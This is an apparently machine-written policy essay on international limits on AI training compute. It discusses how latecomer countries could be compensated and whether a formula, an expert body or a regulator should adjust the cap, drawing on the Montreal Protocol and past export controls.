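| Years that set the HFC baseline | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Freeze | None | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 10% in 2019 | 10% in 2029 | 10% in 2032 |
| Later cuts | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 |
| Final cut | 85% in 2036 | 80% in 2045 | 85% in 2047 |

Russia and four other former Soviet republics have slightly easier early targets than the rest of the developed group. Developing countries also get a more generous baseline, because it includes a larger share of their allowance for an older family of gases. Richer countries pay into a fund that covers the agreed extra costs of switching.

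Unlike the NPT, this arrangement gives no country a permanent privilege. All countries end up with similar cuts, and the richer ones must start first. That suits HFCs because each additional ton does limited damage. If India uses more of them until 2028, the climate gets slightly warmer, and faster cuts elsewhere can make up for it.

For AI, a ten-year delay would amount to an exemption. A follower that started at $10^{24}$ FLOP and quadrupled its compute every year would pass $10^{26}$ in 3.3 years and reach $10^{30}$ by the end of the delay. A baseline set in future years would also encourage followers to do the largest runs they could before those years ended.

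### Room to catch up, but not to overtake

A more cautious version would let followers match the incumbents' existing models but never exceed them. If efficiency triples each year and the incumbent's best old model took $10^{26}$ FLOP, a follower's special limit after $t$ years would be

$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^{t}} \text{ FLOP}$$

The allowance would fall to $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ after one year and $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ after two. After 4.2 years it would meet the common cap of $10^{24}$ and the special treatment would end. For years, followers would have useful models that the common cap would rule out, and nobody could legally use the allowance to build a model more capable than those already in service, at least before post-training.

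This would still bring many developers close to the cap, which worries many supporters of caps, and it would do so sooner. Thirty developers could have models equivalent to $10^{26}$ FLOP within a year or two. A follower that bought 100,000 H100s to do its permitted run in 29 days would also still have the chips when the allowance ended, and could use them to exceed the cap. Requiring followers to rent the compute from inspected data centers would partly solve the problem of leftover chips.

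A government that considers another $10^{26}$ model too dangerous should have to explain why the existing ones can stay in service. It may have a good reason if the main danger is theft or open release, because thirty holders are then worse than three even when all the models are identical. But if it thinks the models themselves may be uncontrollable, it should retire the existing ones too to be consistent. Giving followers extra room makes sense only when a government is confident about the ceiling and worried mostly about fairness.

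### What followers have asked for

Xi Jinping made the most prominent pitch at a September 2026 summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi. Xi (2026), in *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II*, proposed a "BRICS AI open source community", with training courses and cooperation on developing language models. He also said that international rules in general "must be written by all countries". In July he had warned of a "new historical injustice in AI" and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Daily's transcript, *Full text* (2026).

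China is an odd country to speak for followers, since it has far more compute than any of the countries it was addressing. A network built around Chinese models could replace dependence on the United States with dependence on China, although open weights are harder to withdraw than a paid service. The summit's joint declaration doesn't mention Xi's idea, which Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs*, takes as a sign that his audience wasn't persuaded. The omission is weak evidence, because the declaration came out the day before Xi presented the idea. The declaration did ask for international cooperation on access to AI resources.

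The proposal fits a low cap better than a high one. If every permitted model is harmless, sharing the weights is a cheap way to help countries that can't afford to train their own. A high cap might permit models close to a dangerous threshold, and sharing those would be irreversible. Xi didn't propose a cap, and Trump rejected a slowdown that same weekend (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*).

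India used its AI summit in February to propose a path between Washington and Beijing, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026). Ninety-one countries and international organizations endorsed the summit's declaration, which calls for sharing the benefits of AI equitably and respecting national sovereignty, as summarized in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. At the United Nations in September, India's external affairs minister, Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", as IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026) reported. He also stressed "democratic access to AI resources", according to IANS's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026).

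A cap could meet one of those two demands but not the other. A country could have excellent access to foreign models but no right to build a comparable one. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo published by Stanford, finds that control over how AI is built and governed at home has gone from a niche concern to a widely shared priority, which suggests that access alone won't satisfy everyone.

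Winter-Levy and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, sort possible futures for middle powers by how fast the frontier moves and by the "frontier premium", their term for the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the result is "Chokepoint World", in which Washington sharply restricts the best models. They call the other three futures "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Adopt for Advantage".

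A fixed cap that exempted old models would slow progress while leaving a large gap between leaders and followers at first, a situation presumably close to "Tiered Access". As followers caught up, the gap would shrink, and countries would gain more from using AI well than from controlling the best model. So a middle power that fears "Chokepoint World" has a selfish reason to support even an unfair cap.

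Their main advice is to find leverage somewhere in the supply chain. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) also recommends specializing in one part of that chain, among other approaches such as aligning with a superpower. The Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, could demand much more in return for accepting a cap than Kenya or Bangladesh could. If bargaining decides who gets compensation, it will go to the countries with leverage rather than those with the greatest need.

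### Compensation without a higher limit

Followers could get several other things in return for accepting the common cap:

| Remedy | What it answers best | Effect on convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Access to incumbents' models | Need for the benefits of AI | Small, unless followers distill the models |
| Shared revenue | Incumbents' protected profits | Small |
| Data centers on members' territory | Fear of a cut-off | Gives more countries chips for a breakout |
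| Retiring incumbents' old models | Unequal starting points | Removes most of the lead at once |
| Tradable permits | Cost to small companies | Depends on who buys and whether they can combine permits |
| A vote on the limit | Lack of consent | None, unless the voters change the cap |

Access is the quickest to provide. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. If that is right, a country loses little by not training its own model, as long as it can count on using someone else's. *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026) reports that, after the June cut-off, India said Washington had pledged continued access. A later president could easily break such a pledge. Open weights aren't a complete answer either. Abecassis and colleagues point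 out that the license for Meta's Llama models bars most military uses, and that governments may block the release of stronger models.

A copy of the model running in a data center on the follower's own territory would be harder to withdraw. The follower could also bargain by threatening to cut the power. But it could seize the chips and use them for a breakout, so inspectors and remote locks would still be needed, and a lock controlled from abroad would make the follower partly dependent again. Plan A aims to spread AI among many countries for a related reason, to keep any one of them from dominating.

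Compensating followers with money would be simpler. Bornstein and Bedi report that OpenAI handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day. A levy of a tenth of a cent per prompt would raise about \$900 million a year, enough for 900 training runs at MIRI's cap, and would recover some of the profit that the cap protects. But it wouldn't give a government any control over the models its hospitals and army depend on.

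Retiring old models would go furthest toward equal treatment. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed by name the warships its members had to scrap, is a partial precedent. Copies of a model are much easier to hide than battleships, and no developer can prove it has deleted them all. Inspectors could still check that monitored data centers had stopped running the model, which would end most of its commercial value. How much users lose depends on when the model is retired. If efficiency triples each year, the gap between a $10^{26}$ model and new ones at the $10^{24}$ cap would shrink from a hundredfold to tenfold in 2.1 years, so retirement after about two years would be a reasonable compromise.

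Bornstein and Bedi propose tradable permits to make AI more efficient and help smaller companies compete, not to prevent catastrophes. Their permits cover inference only, because they think that capping training compute as well would be unrealistic and would hold back leading research. Each company would get a free allowance

$$A = O \times B \times C$$

where $O$ is the amount of computation it performs for customers, $B$ is a benchmark for the power each operation should need, and $C$ is an adjustment that regulators can set for each company. Efficient companies would have permits left over to sell. Bornstein and Bedi reject equal allowances as unfair to companies like OpenAI, which might have to turn users away. But under their formula a newcomer with no customers gets nothing, so the rule favors incumbents much as an exemption for old models does.

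Their mathematics suggests a better way to help followers. In their model, a company balances performance against a cost of $a$ per unit of computation and a permit price of $b$. Its best choice is

$$x = \left(\frac{k}{a+b}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}$$

where $k$ describes how quickly extra computation improves performance. With $k = 1$ and $b = a$, companies use 29% less computation than they would without permits. The free allowance doesn't appear in the formula. It determines only how many permits a company buys or sells. A regulator could therefore give followers far more permits than incumbents, as compensation, without changing how much computation anyone uses. The model takes the permit price as given and assumes that companies can afford to buy what they need, so the real effect would be less tidy.

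Tradable permits work for a limit on total compute but could defeat a limit on the size of a run. If thirty developers each held a permit for $10^{24}$ FLOP and one bought them all, it could train a model with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The rules would have to let a buyer do more runs at the cap but not combine them into a larger one. Followers that sold their permits would also stay behind, which would slow convergence but leave them as dependent as before.

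A vote is the only remedy on the list that deals with consent directly. In the treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It, every member has one vote in a general conference, but a 15-seat council approves lasting changes to the limits by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats, and other countries are elected to the ten rotating seats. No country has a veto, so the elected members could together outvote the five. MIRI's agreement, by contrast, lets the United States or China block any change. The treaty draft would give followers real power, including the power to raise the cap for their own benefit. But India, for example, would have a vote on the council only in the years when it held a seat.

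## Who should change the limit, a formula, an expert body or a regulator

A vote on the limit is valuable because no number stays right for long. But people who agree that a threshold should change may still disagree about the direction. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, has a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. The largest models grow about fourfold a year, so the threshold would have had to rise to $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ by August 2026 to keep covering only models near the largest. If methods improved threefold a year, it would have had to fall to $1.1 \times 10^{24}$, lower by a factor of 144, to keep covering models of the same capability.

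### Reasons to move it up or down

Regulators usually expect to raise reporting thresholds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes $10^{26}$ FLOP as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny that is meant to rise so that it affects only a few frontier systems. If the threshold stays fixed, regulators' workload grows quickly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al.) reports that only two models had used more than $10^{23}$ FLOP in 2017, but over 200 had by 2024.

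Heim and Koessler's main reason to lower a threshold is that better methods produce the same capability with less compute. They give several reasons to raise one. Regulators may learn that the models above it are harmless. Society may get better at defending itself. And as training gets cheaper, small companies and universities may cross the line, which takes up their time and money and the regulator's. Better methods are therefore a reason both to lower a threshold and to raise it, since they make a given amount of compute more dangerous and also put more developers within reach of it. They treat the efficiency trend as the fastest rate at which a threshold might have to fall, because better defenses could offset some or all of it.

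Not all of these reasons apply to a cap:

| Development | Reporting threshold | Safety cap |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Lower it to catch the same capability, or raise it to spare small developers | Lower it |
| Cheaper chips | Raise it to limit paperwork | Leave it, since a cheaper run is no safer |
| Evidence that models at the line are harmless | Raise it | Raise it |
| Better defenses against misuse | Raise it | Raise it, or lower it more slowly |

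A regulator that raises a reporting threshold to save paperwork leaves some models unexamined, whereas raising a cap because many developers have reached it may lead all of them to build something larger. A legislature that turned a reporting law into a cap would therefore have to rewrite both the penalties and the instructions for updating the number.

### A formula

The simplest approach is to write the rate of decrease into the law. A developer planning next year's training run then knows what the limit will be, and nobody has to win an argument before each cut. The drawback is that the rate may be wrong. Suppose a cap starts at $10^{24}$ FLOP and falls threefold a year, but methods actually improve tenfold. After three years the cap is too high by a factor of

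$$\left(\frac{10}{3}\right)^{3} \approx 37$$

The cap has fallen to $3.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP when it should be at $10^{21}$, so developers at the cap have 37 times the effective compute that the law was meant to allow. If methods instead improve only 1.9-fold a year, as in Patel and Han's experiment, the cap is about four times too low after three years.

Frequent corrections would keep the error small even if the original guess was bad. If somebody measures progress and resets the cap at regular intervals, the largest error in the first example is:

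| Time between corrections | Cap too high by at most |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times |
| 3 years | 37 times |

Heim and Koessler thought American officials should check at least every couple of months whether their reporting threshold needed updating. That interval looks about right for a cap.

Another version of the formula replaces the forecast with an index. Pistillo and colleagues discuss a proposal to define thresholds in effective compute for a particular year, much as economists state prices in the dollars of a particular year. A law might forbid training with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP "of 2023-level effective compute", and the number of actual operations allowed would fall as methods improved. But they note that nobody has agreed on how to calculate effective compute, and that the result depends on the measure of performance. Companies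 would therefore lobby over which measure to use. The index also wouldn't account for better defenses. Governments leave inflation figures to statistical agencies for similar reasons, and an efficiency index would need its own experts.

A formula tied to the largest training run would avoid this measurement problem, but the limit would then follow the leaders' compute whether or not their models were dangerous.

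### An expert body

MIRI's draft agreement would have a Coalition Technical Body of specialists, led by a director-general, revise the limits on training and on unmonitored chips and maintain the list of permitted training methods. Much of its evidence would come from the code, data and finished models of declared runs. For example, if a $10^{23}$ FLOP model did as well as a $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP model from the year before, training methods would have become three times as efficient despite the restrictions on research. The body would also watch for better ways of prompting old models, which can make them more capable without any training.

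Few regulators know this much about the companies they oversee, but the evidence would still be incomplete. Developers are allowed to use only permitted methods in declared runs, so one with a better secret method would have every reason not to declare its run. The tests could then show little progress while a hidden project moved quickly. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would have to supply the missing evidence.

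The body could also act fast, because its director-general could make thirty-day emergency changes. The two governments would appoint the director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and could end the appointment at any time. Both governments would fund the body, and either could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring the two to agree makes the limits harder to relax under short-term pressure.

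That is true of the number itself, but a veto can also stop a cut. Because methods keep improving, deadlock favors the side that wants a looser limit. Adding members to the council, as the draft allows, would make this worse. If each member independently has a 20% chance of vetoing a necessary cut, a council of two would block it 36% of the time and a council of five 67%.

Regulatory capture is another worry. Most people who can judge a frontier training run have worked for a handful of companies and may hope to work for them again. The governments that could dismiss the director-general also host the leading developers and want them to succeed.

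Secrecy would make capture harder to notice. Under the draft, governments might get only a summary of test results, although the director-general could release more if that seemed necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. Some secrecy is reasonable, because if the body cut the cap fivefold and explained exactly why, anyone running a hidden project would learn that a fivefold improvement existed and where to look for it. But if the body gave no reason, a developer couldn't tell whether the cut was based on science or meant to favor a rival.

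Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes regular, detailed reports even though it must protect confidential information. An AI body could similarly publish the size of an efficiency gain, keep the method secret, and let a few outside scientists check the full evidence.

Governments have so far shown more interest in a body that monitors AI safety than in one that sets limits. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the EU had backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international monitoring body.

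### Power delegated to a regulator

A legislature can also set the first number itself and let a regulator change it. Under *Article 51*, in the official text on the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art". A delegated act is a rule the Commission writes under a power granted by an existing law. It takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. To object, the Parliament needs a majority of all its members, and the Council needs a qualified majority.

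The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Heim and Koessler object that more efficient hardware makes a given amount of compute cheaper but no more dangerous. They add that the article leaves out two important reasons, which are better knowledge of which models are risky and changes in how well society can cope with them. The Commission therefore has a fairly strong power to change the limit but poor guidance on how to use it.

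The Commission had not used its power to change this threshold by July 27, 2026, and the consolidated text of that date still sets it at $10^{25}$. An internal note had listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one.

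Staffing may be part of the problem. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people just before its enforcement powers were due to begin in August. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 77 models above the threshold by the end of 2026, or about two for every person in the unit. Leaving a reporting threshold unchanged for two years mostly creates extra work. But if a cap stayed unchanged for that long and methods improved threefold a year, developers would end up with nine times as much effective compute.

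In the United States, Biden's executive order required the Secretary of Commerce to update its thresholds regularly. The main threshold was still $10^{26}$ when Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after it was issued, as a new president can do with any executive order.

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency change the compute thresholds itself. SB 53, which the state passed a year later, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and gives the state's Department of Technology only an advisory role. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend whether to update the definition, but the legislature has to pass any change. The department must try to keep the definition focused on models at the frontier, which will usually mean raising the threshold.

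New York's RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will report annually on large developers. Those reports, and the audits that Illinois's SB 315 requires, should give lawmakers better evidence about whether a definition still fits.

Congress could let a federal regulator change the limit faster. Pistillo and colleagues suggest interim final rules, which take effect before the public comments on them. They warn that Congress would have to grant this power explicitly, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Fixed review dates would also help. In a survey of federal agencies that they cite, all said periodic reviews had led to real improvements at least some of the time, and agencies were more likely to conduct reviews when they had a clear interval to follow.

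### Ozone and supercomputers

The Montreal Protocol shows that many countries can tighten a limit together without negotiating a new treaty each time. Its members can speed up the cuts for chemicals it already covers through an "adjustment". They first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. An adjustment binds every member, including those that opposed it, six months after formal notice, without ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which countries must ratify.

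In 1987, developed countries agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals damaging the ozone layer, by the late 1990s. An adjustment in 1990 required them to stop almost completely by 2000, and another in 1992 moved that date to 1996. In 2007, countries agreed to phase out HCFCs, which had replaced many CFCs, ten years earlier than planned. Expert panels reassess the evidence at least every four years, but governments make the decisions.

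American export limits on powerful computers went the other way. In 1997, Congress required companies to notify the government before selling certain countries, including China, India and Russia, a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Presidents then raised the limit five times:

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
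| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

This was a 95-fold increase in just over four years, much faster than individual chips were improving. Congress had made the president justify each increase and wait 180 days, but later cut the wait to 60. Congress's auditors complained in 2002 that the government hadn't properly justified the latest increase.

There was a good argument for raising the export limit. Ordinary business computers had become as fast as the machines it was meant to control, and buyers could link several small ones together. An export limit does little good if customers can get the same performance elsewhere. That argument doesn't apply to a training cap, because a dangerous training run is no safer when more people can afford it.

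Who made money from a change probably explains much of the difference between the two cases. Some CFC producers had substitutes to sell, so a faster phase-out could help them. Computer makers gained from every increase in the export limit, and no comparable industry wanted it lower. AI developers look more like the computer makers, but a leader that is allowed to keep using a large model from before the cap could lobby for a lower limit, because this would stop followers from catching up with that model.

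The Montreal procedure would also be slow for AI. Members must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before they meet, and it takes effect at least six months after they adopt it. Methods would improve about threefold in that year, and the members might still disagree about the cut.

### Comparing the three

| | Formula | Expert body | Regulator with delegated power |
|---|---|---|---|
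| Speed | Immediate for the expected trend, but no response to surprises | Days, if it may act before governments approve | Months, or years if it hesitates |
| Most likely error | A wrong rate that compounds | Missing evidence about secret work | Leaving the number alone while methods improve |
| Legitimacy | Lawmakers approve the rule once | Weak unless governments can overrule it | Stronger, since lawmakers grant the power and can take it back |
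| Lobbying | Mostly over the starting level and rate | Aimed at a few specialists, often out of sight | Continuous, but easier for the public to see |

For a reporting threshold, the regulator seems good enough. Mistakes in setting it do fairly little harm, and companies deserve a chance to comment on rules that affect them. A cap needs a faster process that doesn't depend on governments agreeing to act every few months.

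### Automatic cuts with a political brake

One solution is to combine the three. The cap would fall on a schedule, say by a factor of three each year, unless a qualified majority of governments voted to skip a cut. A technical body could order an immediate extra cut in an emergency. Only a vote by governments could raise the cap.

This is a ratchet, a rule that makes it easier to move a limit in one direction than in the other. It makes sense only if a cap that is too high would do much more harm than one that is too low. Someone who expects most of the forbidden models to be harmless should prefer the opposite default, where the cap stays the same until governments vote to lower it.

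The main benefit is that deadlock no longer loosens the limit. If a 15-member council, like the one in the treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It, needs ten votes to stop a cut, and each member is equally likely to vote either way, the council stops a necessary cut 15% of the time. The figure would be 50% if a simple majority could stop it, and almost 100% if any single member could. Real votes wouldn't be independent, since the same companies would lobby many of the governments, but a high threshold would still help.

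European delegated acts already take effect unless somebody objects. But the Commission has to propose a change first, and it hasn't proposed one for this threshold. A scheduled cut wouldn't need a proposal.

If methods instead improve tenfold a year, the schedule is too slow, and the cap is 3.3 times too high after a year. If the technical body notices by then, it can order an emergency cut to close the gap and recommend a faster schedule. Under MIRI's rule, that cut would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it, so either government could undo it by doing nothing. It would be safer to let six of the 15 members keep the emergency cut in force, the same number that can already protect a scheduled cut.

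Emergency power also needs limits. If the body lowers the cap when a developer is, say, two months into a legal three-month run, it should normally pause the run instead of canceling it, so that a false alarm delays the developer by a month but doesn't waste the whole investment. The body also shouldn't be able to renew an emergency cut indefinitely after failing to win those six votes, since the thirty-day limit would then have no effect.

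If methods improve only 1.9-fold a year, the scheduled cuts will leave the cap about four times too low after three years. Governments could correct this without voting for an increase, by skipping the cuts for about two years while methods caught up. But if research on methods stopped, the cap would be 27 times too low after three years, and only an increase could fix it.

The hybrid works least well for raising the cap. Even if several years of tests showed that models at the cap were harmless, and hospitals and small companies would benefit from better ones, a country with an exempt older model might vote against an increase because the low cap protects its lead. A regular vote on raising the cap, with the technical body's findings published beforehand, would at least make that country defend its position in public. Requiring only a simple majority would make obstruction harder, but it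 would also make it easier for followers to raise the cap for their own benefit.

The schedule also needs a stopping point, because inspectors can't find ever smaller groups of chips. Automatic cuts could end at $10^{22}$ FLOP, for example, and governments would then have to decide whether going lower justified the extra surveillance.

If only the United States and China had votes, stopping a cut would take both of them, so either could hold the other to the schedule. Both governments might find that commitment too strong to accept. MIRI's draft lets a country withdraw with a year's notice, though the country would have to give up its large chip clusters. A government that could neither stop the cuts nor win an increase would have more reason to leave, and the limit would offer little protection if one of the two leading powers left.
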